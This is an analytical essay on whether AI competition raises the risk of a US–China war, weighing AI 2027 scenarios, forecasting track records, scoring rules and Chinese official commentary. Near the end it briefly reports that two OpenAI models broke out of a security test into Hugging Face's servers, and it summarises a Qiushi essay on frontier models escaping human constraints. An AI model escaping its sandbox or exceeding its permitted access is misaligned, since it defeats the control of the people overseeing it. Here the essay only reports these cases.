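War can be much more likely than any one story about how it starts, because it could also start in other ways, including most of RAND's six routes. If ten stories each had a 2% chance and no two could happen together, the chance of war would be 20%. Likewise, the events in AI 2027 could continue in many ways besides its two peaceful endings.

Scenario writers can reply that scenarios are meant to expose assumptions. A step-by-step scenario has to specify who acts, when, and with what resources, which a general claim about "rising tensions" can leave out. Others can then change one assumption and see what follows. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) does this by giving AI 2027's leading American company two rivals, each only a month behind it. That change could affect the risk of war, because China could no longer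 stop American progress by disabling a single company.

This is a good defence of scenarios, but it applies only to the assumptions that change from one version to another. AI 2027 has no ending in which the negotiations fail. A third ending, with the same events up to 2028 and then a war, would have shown more clearly which decisions kept the peace in the other two.

### The moving date of greatest danger

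The timing forecasts behind *AI 2027* have changed several times. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo 2026) updates forecasts of when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Over three months, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited faster progress in AI coding, and estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research, a later milestone, was the end of 2028.

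These revisions also move the period when war is most likely, if the rest of the scenario is right. In AI 2027, AI automates coding in early 2027. The White House asks for its attack plan about five months after that, and the deal in the slowdown ending comes about 16 months after coding is automated. At 65% of that speed, these gaps become about eight and 25 months.

| Forecast | AI automates coding | Implied period of greatest danger |
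|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | early 2027 | August 2027 to July 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | late 2029 | mid-2030 to late 2031 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | mid-2028 | early 2029 to mid-2030 |
| Lifland, early 2026 | early 2032 | late 2032 to early 2034 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | mid-2030 | early 2031 to mid-2032 |

A revision of this size would matter little for a question about war before 2035, because all these periods end before then. It would matter more for Manifold's market on an invasion of Taiwan before 2030, because Kokotajlo's April forecast moved most of the dangerous period from after that deadline to before it. The market's price showed no lasting change that spring, so its traders either didn't share his view of the danger or already expected faster progress.

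The dates for AGI and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that worried Aschenbrenner still coincide, but both have moved later. Kokotajlo's dangerous period now starts in 2029, and American officials doubt that China will invade Taiwan in 2027 but think the risk may rise from 2028. Kokotajlo's latest revisions also weaken the case in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* that war might come before AGI, because that case rested partly on AGI arriving later than he now expects.

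Uncertainty about timing also makes a short period of danger hard to see in forecasts. Suppose someone expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the chance of war during one dangerous year, which is equally likely to be any of the next ten. Their forecast would show only one extra percentage point of risk in each year. Forecasters could therefore expect risk to peak around the arrival of AGI even if crowd forecasts show no peak.

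## How accurate have forecasts of war been?

Forecasters have given useful warning of some recent wars, mostly in the last few weeks before they began. Five weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, Metaculus users thought an invasion more likely than not, but in December 2021 they had given it only a 35% chance. There is much less evidence about forecasts made years ahead. None of it can show whether the annual risk of a great-power war is 1% or 3%, because it would take about 147 years without a war to favor the lower rate by 20 to 1.

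### Ukraine in 2022

Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine during 2022 at 35% on 12 December 2021, 52% on 18 January 2022, 65% on 12 February and 89% on 22 February, two days before the full-scale invasion, according to the site's *Ukraine Conflict* (2022). The forecast was back down to 44% on 31 January, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting* (2022), a blog post comparing forecasting platforms.

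A standard way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The December forecast scores (1 − 0.35)² = 0.42, worse than answering 50%, and the one from 22 February scores 0.01. The low forecast in December wasn't necessarily a mistake, since Putin may not have made up his mind by then.

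Other crowds were slower than Metaculus. Manifold stood at 36% on 14 February and barely reached 50% before the invasion. Good Judgment's superforecasters also seem to have trailed Metaculus, though Astral Codex Ten warns that the platforms used different wording and deadlines. Some closing figures may overstate how well crowds predicted the invasion. The last crowd forecast on RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) was 89%, but the question resolved on 28 February, four days after the invasion began, so people may have entered some of those forecasts once it was under way.

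Metaculus also had a second forecast, which gave more weight to users with the best track records. Shortly before the invasion it stood at 65%, while the ordinary community forecast was 79%, according to *900 forecasters on whether Russia will invade Ukraine*. The weighted forecast was therefore less accurate in this case.

Scholars did about as well as the crowds. Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues (2022) polled American international relations scholars between 16 December and 31 January for *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*. Of the 378 who answered the question on Ukraine, 56% expected Russia to use new military force there within a year, 20% did not and 24% didn't know. A limited operation in the east would have counted, and Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* criticises the poll for not asking about a full-scale invasion. The scholars did at least distinguish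 Ukraine from Taiwan, since only 11% of the other half of the sample, who answered a similar question about China and Taiwan, expected an attack.

*Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, a study of what experts wrote before the invasion, found that those who doubted it would happen mostly argued from the massive costs to Russia and paid too little attention to how willing its leaders had become to take risks. Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster, told 80,000 Hours (2022) that he had made the same mistake in January, when he thought an invasion made no sense and so probably wouldn't happen. This error matters for forecasts of great-power war because the best argument for expecting peace between nuclear powers is also that a war would be ruinous for whoever started it.

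Clay Graubard, who runs a forecasting website, did much better. He put the probability at 62% on 1 January, 88% at the start of February and 99% by 21 February. Towards the end he spent eight or nine hours a day on the question, and he had a theory of what each side wanted and what it would give up to get it. But people sought him out because he had been right. With thousands of forecasters, a few will predict any given war early, so one success doesn't show who will predict the next one early.

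Forecasters then badly misjudged the war itself. Metaculus users put the chance that Kyiv would fall by April as high as 90% on the first day of fighting, and at 69% on 28 February. Two weeks later they put it at 14%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), and a week after that at 2%. They were slower to lower their forecast that Russia would take at least three of six large cities by June. It was still 53% on 21 March, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022), and fell to 5% only in the following month. Russia took two of the six, Kherson and Mariupol.

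Some commentators were right about whether Russia would invade Ukraine or about how the war would go, but not both. The strategist Edward Luttwak correctly thought Ukraine would be very hard to conquer, and concluded that Putin wouldn't try. Anatoly Karlin and Richard Hanania, two writers who predicted the invasion, expected Ukrainian resistance to collapse. Forecasting whether a war will start is evidently a different skill from forecasting how it will go, and the estimates of whether a war over Taiwan would stay limited or turn nuclear depend on the second.

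### Iran, India and Pakistan

In 2025, crowds of forecasters thought an Israeli attack on Iran was a serious possibility but were not confident it would happen. On Good Judgment Open's *Will the Israeli Defense Forces (IDF) attempt to execute a military strike* (2025), the final forecast from 45 users was a 54% chance of a strike before November. Israel attacked on the night of 12 June.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will Iran be at war with another country in the next year?* (2024) had 140 forecasters, but the final forecast was only 29%. To resolve as yes, the question required a declaration of war or a statement by a senior Iranian leader that the country was at war. Israel and Iran had exchanged strikes in October 2024 without meeting either condition, so a forecaster could reasonably expect the same of the next exchange. Khamenei made such a statement on 13 June 2025.

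American forces bombed Iran nine days after the Israeli attack. The RAND Forecasting Initiative had opened a question about this, *Will the United States launch a kinetic strike against Iran* (2025), on 18 June, when the war was already under way. Platforms often add questions once a conflict is in the news, so their archives contain many forecasts about well-known crises and few about wars that surprised everyone.

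Later in 2025, users answering Good Judgment Open's *Will the US national military forces attempt to execute a military strike* at one point gave a 9% chance of an American strike on Iran before 23 December. No strike came before that date, so 9% looks like a good forecast, but the United States attacked about two months later. The best-documented sign that anyone foresaw the 2026 war is a surge of bets on Polymarket an hour before the first strikes, and those bets were probably based on leaks.

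The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a poor test of forecasters. Gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir on 22 April, India struck Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May. In March, a forecaster would have had little evidence beyond how often the two countries fight, and after the shooting, forecasters had only two weeks before India struck. Sentinel's forecast of nuclear escalation can't be scored because the fighting stopped well short of 1,000 deaths.

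### Alarms that came to nothing

Forecasters seem to underestimate the risk of war if we look only at wars that happened, because every forecast below 100% then looks too low. Forecasts of events that didn't happen are just as important.

In late February 2022, Metaculus users gave a 12% chance that Russia would invade a country other than Ukraine that year. The probability on a small Manifold market was 30%. Russia did not invade another country, and Metaculus' *Will Russia invade any country other than Ukraine in 2022?* (2022) resolved no.

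Metaculus also recruited 13 of its best forecasters to estimate the nuclear risk. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives their median forecasts, as of 24 March, for the rest of that year: 11% for any Russian nuclear explosion, including a test, 2% for one that killed someone outside Russia, and 0.35% for a full-scale exchange with the United States. They also gave a 35% chance that Russia would place nuclear weapons in Belarus. None of these happened in 2022, but Russia announced the Belarus deployment in 2023.

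| Event | Source | Date of forecast | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia invades Ukraine in 2022 | Metaculus | 12 December 2021 | 35% | yes | 0.42 |
| Russia invades Ukraine in 2022 | Astral Codex Ten, from Manifold | 14 February 2022 | 36% | yes | 0.41 |
| Russia invades Ukraine in 2022 | Metaculus | 22 February 2022 | 89% | yes | 0.01 |
| Kyiv falls by April 2022 | Astral Codex Ten, from Metaculus | 28 February 2022 | 69% | no | 0.48 |
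| Russia invades another country in 2022 | Astral Codex Ten, from Metaculus | 28 February 2022 | 12% | no | 0.01 |
| Russia places nuclear weapons in Belarus in 2022 | Metaculus | 24 March 2022 | 35% | no | 0.12 |
| Any Russian nuclear explosion in 2022 | Metaculus | 24 March 2022 | 11% | no | 0.01 |
| Israel strikes Iran before November 2025 | Good Judgment Open | June 2025 | 54% | yes | 0.21 |
| Iran at war within a year | RAND Forecasting Initiative | June 2025 | 29% | yes | 0.50 |

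An average of these scores would mean little, because this is a list of famous cases and several of them concern the same war.

Forecasters don't necessarily exaggerate just because a few events they thought possible didn't happen. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 39% chance of a deadly clash between China and India, 21% for China and Taiwan, and 8% for China and the United States. None of these clashes happened. If all three forecasts were exactly right and the events were independent, the chance that none would happen was 0.61 × 0.79 × 0.92, or 44%.

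### Forecasts made decades ahead

Most of the estimates of a US–China war look many years ahead, and very few forecasts of that kind have been scored. The best evidence comes from a paper by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* examines forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, the last of which could not be checked until 2022.

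In both years, participants estimated how likely each country on a list was to declare ita nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that secession, force or negotiation would change borders in 40 cases, including those of Russia and Ukraine and of China and Taiwan. Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists in each subject with well-educated people from other fields.

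The specialists were clearly better than the generalists at forecasting nuclear proliferation, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of getting the bomb, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. The specialists scored 0.097 on borders and the generalists 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors on borders also grew two and a half times as fast as errors on proliferation. If that trend continued, border forecasts looking a little more than 50 years ahead would be no better than answering 50% every time.

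Great-power war probably resembles the forecasting questions about border changes more than those about nuclear proliferation. A bomb programme takes years and needs reactors or centrifuges that outsiders can watch. Borders often change because a leader decides to attack, as in Georgia and Ukraine. The forecasts of border change were on average too low.

The study had only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so a person who thought the chance was 3% had to choose between 0% and 10%. They answered zero 65% of the time. The results therefore can't show whether anyone can tell a small risk from a very small one.

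The 1997 participants also estimated the chance of nuclear war. The proliferation specialists gave it a 5% chance within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. There was no nuclear war, so the specialists scored better, at 0.01 compared with 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a single nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, with the specialists scoring 0.85 and the others 0.73.

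### The 2022 tournament

A larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, began in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, published a check of the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by then. Those questions covered nuclear and biological weapons, climate technology and AI, so they test people's ability to forecast war only indirectly.

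Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate in the tournament covered by Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than assuming that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat assuming no change, and it did not beat extending current trends.

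A rule that always predicts no change is hard to beat on war because great-power wars are rare. Someone who had predicted every year since 1953 that the great powers would not fight each other would have been right every time, but the same prediction would give no warning when a war was about to start.

The participants' largest errors were about AI. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 10% to the results that occurred, and experts 25%. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Forecasters who underestimate the speed of AI progress will also expect any increase in the risk of war that AI causes to come later than it does.

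The participants who were most accurate on the tournament's short-term questions had much the same views about catastrophe by 2100 as the least accurate. The organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term estimates to trust.

### Statistical models and AI forecasters

Researchers also build statistical models that give early warning of conflict. One of the best known is ViEWS, a project of researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, which publishes monthly forecasts of battle deaths up to three years ahead. These models learn from past data on factors such as recent violence, political institutions and poverty. They are good at identifying the countries where fighting is likely, largely because most fighting happens where there was fighting before. They are worse at predicting new wars in peaceful places.

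Conflict is hard to forecast partly because it rarely breaks out. Suppose a model flags 80% of the countries where a conflict is about to break out and clears 80% of the others. If new conflicts break out in three of 160 countries in a year, the model will flag 2.4 of those three on average, along with 31 countries that stay peaceful. Only about one warning in fourteen would be right, even though the model is "80% accurate". Great-power war is even harder to forecast, because the data since 1945 give a model at most one case to learn from, Korea.

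AI forecasting systems are usually general-purpose language models inside a program that makes them search for evidence, split up the work and settle on a probability. In mid-2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best of them would score about 31 on a scale that Metaculus uses, compared with 36 for its top professionals. The AI scores had been rising by 0.9 points a month. At that rate, they would match the professionals' score around the start of 2027.

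In the spring round of the Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions on subjects such as elections and whether the United States would attack Iran, people took the first two places and an AI system came third. With so few questions, luck greatly affects the rankings. Only two of the ten best people in the spring were also in the top ten partway through the summer round, when one system from the company whose AI had come third was around 40th.

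The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the error comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove. This seems especially plausible for a war several years away, because leaders may not have decided on it yet. But AI systems could read far more evidence than people do about things that are already settled, such as how many ships China can build.

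Astral Codex Ten notes that there is much less evidence about how well AI systems forecast long-term or very unusual events. Two leading systems put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with checks on data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. *AI 2040* put the chance of something like its own proposed deal at 5–20%. No past treaty is similar enough to show which estimate is more accurate.

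### Why a good record says little about rare wars

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A few hundred ordinary questions are enough for a rough check. Checking forecasts of 1% or 3% takes far more questions, and there are few about war to check. Metaculus reports that by March 2022 it had resolved 865 questions, but only 20 in its armed-conflict category and three in its nuclear one.

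Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 20 unrelated wars. If she is right, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. If the true chance of each is 3%, the chance that none happens is still 54%. Twenty outcomes without a war are therefore only one and a half times as likely if the risk of each war is 1% as if it is 3%.

With great-power war, there is only one history to observe. Every peaceful year is slightly more likely if the annual risk is 1% than if it is 3%, by a factor of 0.99/0.97, or 1.02. Someone who starts out thinking the two rates equally likely would need n peaceful years to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the lower one, where

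(0.99/0.97)ⁿ = 20, so n = ln(20)/ln(0.99/0.97) = 2.996/0.0204 = 147 years

Ten peaceful years would bring the odds to only 1.2 to 1. Peace probably wouldn't last the 147 years either, since even if the risk is 1% a year, the chance of that is 23%. A war in any given year is three times as likely under the higher rate, so one war would cancel the evidence from about 54 years of peace. All of this also assumes that the risk stays constant, which the transition to AGI might change.

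Scoring rules don't help much in judging forecasts of war. If there is no war, a forecast of 1% has a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of 5% has a score of 0.0025, a difference of 0.0024. On an ordinary question where the event happens, the difference between saying 60% and saying 70% is 0.07, about 29 times as large. A forecaster whose probability of war was five times too high or too low could make up for it with a slightly better forecast of a single election.

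| Forecast of war | Brier score if no war | Brier score if war | Logarithmic penalty if no war | Logarithmic penalty if war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.0 |

Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic scoring rule for catastrophes because it penalizes forecasters much more than the Brier score does for dismissing something that then happens. If war comes, a forecaster who said 1% does worse than one who said 5% by 0.08 on the Brier score and by 1.6 on the logarithmic score. The larger penalty gives forecasters a stronger reason to take small risks seriously, but it doesn't make their forecasts any easier to check, because it applies only if there is a war.

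Forecasters also disagree about which base rate to use for events with little or no precedent. In the 2022 tournament, some took the base rate of nuclear catastrophe to be zero, while others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team wrote that the choice could change the estimate by "an order of magnitude, or even more", according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median superforecaster gave a 1.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024, and the median expert gave 2%. No nuclear weapon did, and the Brier scores of the two forecasts differ by 0.0002.

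### Whether skill carries over

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who are accurate on related short-term questions probably know something useful about war. Tetlock and colleagues found some support for this. The proliferation specialists did better at both 5 and 25 years. They were also more logical about how fast a risk should add up over time, whereas many other participants raised their forecasts too little as the period got longer. Tetlock and colleagues argue that giving a good record no weight would require certainty that the future will have nothing in common with the past.

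The tournament's finding that short-term accuracy had no relation to views on long-term risk is evidence to the contrary, but it is weaker than it looks. The participants were all fairly good, and the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so any relation between skill and views would have been hard to detect. The questions about hydrogen prices and AI benchmarks may also have had little to do with judging nuclear risk.

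Skill at forecasting war is easiest to believe in when forecasters have been tested on short-term questions about steps towards war. They can get regular feedback on whether a Chinese exercise will turn into a blockade, two coastguards will collide, or a government will send troops after threatening to. Someone who often gets these right should be better than average at judging how close a crisis is to becoming a war. The Ukraine forecasts improved as Russia took such steps, moving blood supplies and changing its rules on conscripts. China would also have to make visible preparations before invading Taiwan, so forecasters might again give a few weeks' warning.

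A forecast for 2035 can't draw on such signs, and a forecaster's good short-term record should change it less. Suppose someone thinks annual risks of 1% and 3% are equally likely, for an average of 2%. She then learns that the forecaster who says 1% has a much better short-term record than the one who says 3%, and gives the 1% forecast three times as much weight as the other. Her estimate of the annual risk falls to 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 3%, or 1.5%, and her estimate of the chance of war over ten years falls from 18% to 14%.

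## Do AI analysts and China specialists disagree about the risk?

The published numbers don't support the common claim that people who study AI expect war more than people who study China do. AI analysts have written the most alarming stories about a US–China race, but almost none of them give a probability of war. Analysts who follow China's military and general forecasters roughly agree on the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan when their estimates cover the same period. AI analysts and China specialists do disagree about why a war might start, and above all about whether a lead in AI could give one country power over the other.

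### Matching the questions

The table gives an annual hazard for each source that includes a probability. Surveys that only count how many people agree with a statement can't be converted into an annual hazard.

| Type of source | Source | Event | Horizon | Result | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | Clare's model and Laplace's rule | Great-power war | ten years | 9–26% | 0.9–3.0% |
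| Forecasting crowd | MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, November 2025 | US–China war with 1,000 battle deaths | before 2035 | 15% | 1.8% |
| Crowd asked about AGI | Metaculus, November 2025 | World War III | five years after AGI | 8% | 0.8% if AGI arrives at the start of 2031 |
| Single forecaster | McGuire and Ottinger, 2025 | Invasion of Taiwan with US intervention | ten years | 12.5% | 1.3% |
| Forecasting crowd | Metaculus, July 2025 | Full-scale invasion of Taiwan | before 2026 | 5% | 11% |
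| Defence analysts | Janes, April 2025 | Large-scale invasion of Taiwan | 6–12 months | 7% | 7–15% |
| Forecasting crowd | Metaculus, November 2025 | Full-scale invasion of Taiwan | before 2028 | 10% | 5% |
| Research firm | Continuum Economics, 2026 | Invasion of Taiwan | 2027, or 2027–28 | 5–10% | 3–11% |
| Prediction market | Polymarket, July 2026 | Offensive to take any part of Taiwan | end of 2026 | 4% | 9% |
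| International relations experts | von Sydow, from a 2023 survey | Any Chinese force against Taiwan | one year | median 10–19% | 11–21% |
| China and security specialists | Kavanagh, early 2025 | Invasion of Taiwan | five years | about 85% call it unlikely | not convertible |
| Strategists | Atlantic Council, late 2025 | China tries to take Taiwan by force | ten years | 70% agree | not convertible |
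| Security practitioners asked about AI | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, mid-2026 | AI raises the risk of US–China escalation | none | 54% agree | not convertible |
| AI strategist | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI race ends during a world war | none | "a real chance" | not convertible |

The estimates match most closely for 2025. In July of that year, Metaculus users gave a 5% chance of an invasion before January, which is about 11% a year. Janes's estimate from three months earlier is equivalent to 7% a year if it covers twelve months and 15% if it covers six. The later Metaculus forecast of about 5% a year also falls within Continuum's range. But Janes and Continuum are only two firms, and neither is a panel of China scholars. The experts in von Sydow's survey gave a higher figure, but it was for any use of force, which could be much milder than an invasion.

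There are almost no estimates to compare for a direct US–China war. No panel of China specialists has published a probability. The only estimate on the AI side comes from the few dozen Metaculus users who answered the question about AGI, and they may not be AI specialists. Their annual rate is lower, but it is for a much deadlier event. The claim that AI analysts think war is more likely than China specialists do is therefore untested, though it could still be true.

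AI analysts and China specialists probably seem to disagree because people compare their answers to different questions. A scenario about an AI race in 2028 sounds much more worrying than the American intelligence agencies' judgement that China has no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, but both could be right. And the most alarming survey result in the table comes from strategists, most of whom don't work on AI.

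### How soon, and how decisive

AI analysts and China specialists disagree less about when AGI will arrive than one might expect. Most of the strategists and security practitioners in recent surveys expect it within about ten years, and Kokotajlo expects it sooner. Someone who expects AGI five years later than he does, but agrees with him about what would follow, has almost as much reason to worry about war.

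The larger disagreement is about how much a lead in AI would matter. For *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson interviewed a dozen experts on China and AI, including Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Sheehan contrasts his view with that of the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who has said that it's all over if America loses AI to China. Sheehan accepts that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has a reason to race whatever the other does. But he doubts that superintelligence would give either a decisive advantage, and says that nuclear security specialists have a very hard time believing it could.

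Fearon takes much the same view, and Aschenbrenner the opposite one. If a country that falls behind can still destroy its rival's cities, it keeps its independence and has little reason to start a war. If it expects to lose that ability, it may have a strong reason to fight while its weapons still work.

Disagreement about whether a lead in AI would be decisive can matter much more than disagreement about timing. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an AI analyst gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2035 and a 50% chance that a lead would then be decisive, while a China specialist gives 50% and 5%. The analyst's overall chance of a decisive lead is 40%, which is 16 times the specialist's 2.5%. Timing accounts for a factor of 1.6 and decisiveness for a factor of ten.

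The Chinese scholars Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* that comparing AI with nuclear weapons is a mistake because it hides real differences in how the two technologies work and affect security. They also warn that a Cold War framing leaves out every country except the United States and China. Their criticism applies to both camps, because people who expect deterrence to hold as it did in the Cold War rely on the same comparison as people who call AI the new atomic bomb.

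### Does Beijing believe in a race?

Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that neither the United States nor China has imposed secrecy and technology controls as strict as those of the nuclear arms race. The US government has even let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China. The historian Niall Ferguson disagrees. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he describes a barely controlled race between two superpowers and sees little sign of an arms control agreement.

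Sheehan's explanation is that the two governments think about AI differently. Xi treats it as a way to improve many industries, from manufacturing to scientific research, while Americans judge each new result by whether it means AGI is close. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di also describes a competition, but for customers. He wants China to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt its AI.

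Chinese companies may be more ambitious about AGI than their government. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who calls himself an outlier on this, told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe. In a leaked transcript from May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appeared devoted to building AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a review of recent Chinese statements, reports that another developer, Zhipu, wants its next model to train itself fully. jacquesthibs thinks Chinese firms now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

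That distinction matters for war because a company can want to build AI as good as a skilled worker without its government fearing that a rival will soon use AI to disarm it. Chorzempa also says that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on safety and security. If the Chinese government also expects to catch up, it has less reason to attack.

### What Chinese officials write about AI

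Chinese officials have become more concerned about AI safety, but their concern remains tied to competition with the United States, as Sheehan (2024) had already observed. In April 2025 Xi called AI a "strategic technology" at a Politburo study session, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot*. The AI researcher Zeng Yi warned in *People's Daily* (人民日报, 2026) that an AI arms race could do immeasurable harm. In the English version, published by *China Daily*, he said it would be better to slow down a little and build a solid foundation for safety.

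In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a security test and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) wrote that more and more people see loss of control over AI as a real risk, and blamed American policy for giving safety too little attention.

In September, American AI leaders warned of human extinction and called for slower development. Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). In an earlier Straits Times column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), she argued that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

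Then, on 16 November, *Qiushi* itself published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), Qing Yuan's essay on the challenges of governing AI. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. Jacquesthibs adds that some readers take the essay as the journal's own view and that it doesn't call for a slowdown.

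The essay is weak evidence that Beijing fears losing a race. Qing Yuan worries about a widening gap between rich and poor countries, because a few developed countries hold 87% of large models. The essay refers to the United States only indirectly, as one of the "certain countries" whose export controls and exclusive clubs it says have damaged trust between great powers. It also warns that AI command systems leave less time for decisions and that an algorithm's misjudgement could make a conflict escalate quickly. American practitioners gave a similar answer when Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about military risks. Qing Yuan and the practitioners are both worried about accidents, which could happen even if neither country believes in a race to superintelligence.

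The proposed remedies are modest. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (求是网, 2026), published on the journal's website, repeats the advice to keep AI under human control and to start cooperation in less sensitive areas such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. But a government planning to race, or to attack a rival that was winning, would not announce it in a public journal.

### Taiwan or AI as the trigger

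China specialists mostly expect a war to start over Taiwan, for reasons that have little to do with AI. In the Atlantic Council survey, some respondents who expected China to use force also thought the United States would still have the strongest military in 2036. They evidently don't think China would wait until it was stronger, or that it would attack only if it was about to fall far behind. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, by contrast, expect states to attack each other's AI programmes. Rendall and colleagues take a middle position, expecting an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous.

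The specialists' evidence suggests that China is willing to wait. Ekaterina Zaklyazminskaya, who studies China at the Russian Academy of Sciences, told Lenta.ru that Beijing does not intend to use force over Taiwan at this stage (*Вероятность войны США и Китая из-за Тайваня оценили*, 2026). She thinks it prefers peaceful means, such as appealing to the islanders' ties with the mainland, but doesn't rule out force. American intelligence agencies and most of Kavanagh's respondents reached similar conclusions about the next few years.

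The purge of China's generals is harder to interpret. MCU Insights, a US Marine Corps University publication, collects explanations for the fall of Zhang Youxia, Xi's top general. *The Economist* suggested that military reform had disappointed Xi, that Zhang or his family was corrupt, or that Xi feared Zhang's growing influence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported a suspicion that Zhang had leaked nuclear information to the United States.

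These explanations have different implications for an invasion. If reform had failed, or corruption had left units with bad equipment, China's forces would be less ready than they look. If Zhang had simply become too powerful, his removal would be little evidence about the troops or ships, though replacing senior commanders would still disrupt planning for a while. The American officials who expect a delay may well be right about the next year or two, but the purges alone aren't enough to predict how ready the army will be in 2032.

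Any outsider's knowledge of China is also limited. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024) recalls that the journalist Edgar Snow, who had extraordinary access to Mao's circle, wrote in 1962 that the gaps in information about China, including its military preparedness, seemed limitless. American intelligence at the time was not much better informed. Specialists know far more about China today, but a decision to attack might involve only Xi and a few others.

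### Why past restraint may not be a guide

AI analysts can accept this evidence and still expect more danger. China has been getting stronger for most of the past forty years, so it could usually improve its position by waiting. Its restraint then is weak evidence about what it would do if it might lose its independence by waiting a few months. Aschenbrenner's essays and *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* both depend on the idea that incentives could suddenly change in this way.

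The argument is sound in one respect, since a record of peace under one set of incentives can't settle what happens under another. But it doesn't show that China would attack, and there is some historical evidence against that. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first atomic test and decided not to. The comparison is imperfect because a few bombs would not have made China dominant.

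A more recent test came in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the United States a sudden lead in AI hacking. A commentary in China-US Focus said the "Mythos Moment" had upset the global balance of technology, and that China should respond by breaking Western monopolies and promoting reform of global governance. One commentary can't show what Chinese leaders thought, and the lead was far smaller than the one Aschenbrenner imagines, but most China specialists would have predicted this reaction.

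### Would Beijing notice in time?

A closing window could cause a war only if Beijing noticed it after the American lead became threatening and before that lead became decisive. Some Chinese writers think the lead is shrinking, and a leader who agreed would not see a window closing. Zhou Li (周, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, cites a ranking of 189 models in which Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, came fourth, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

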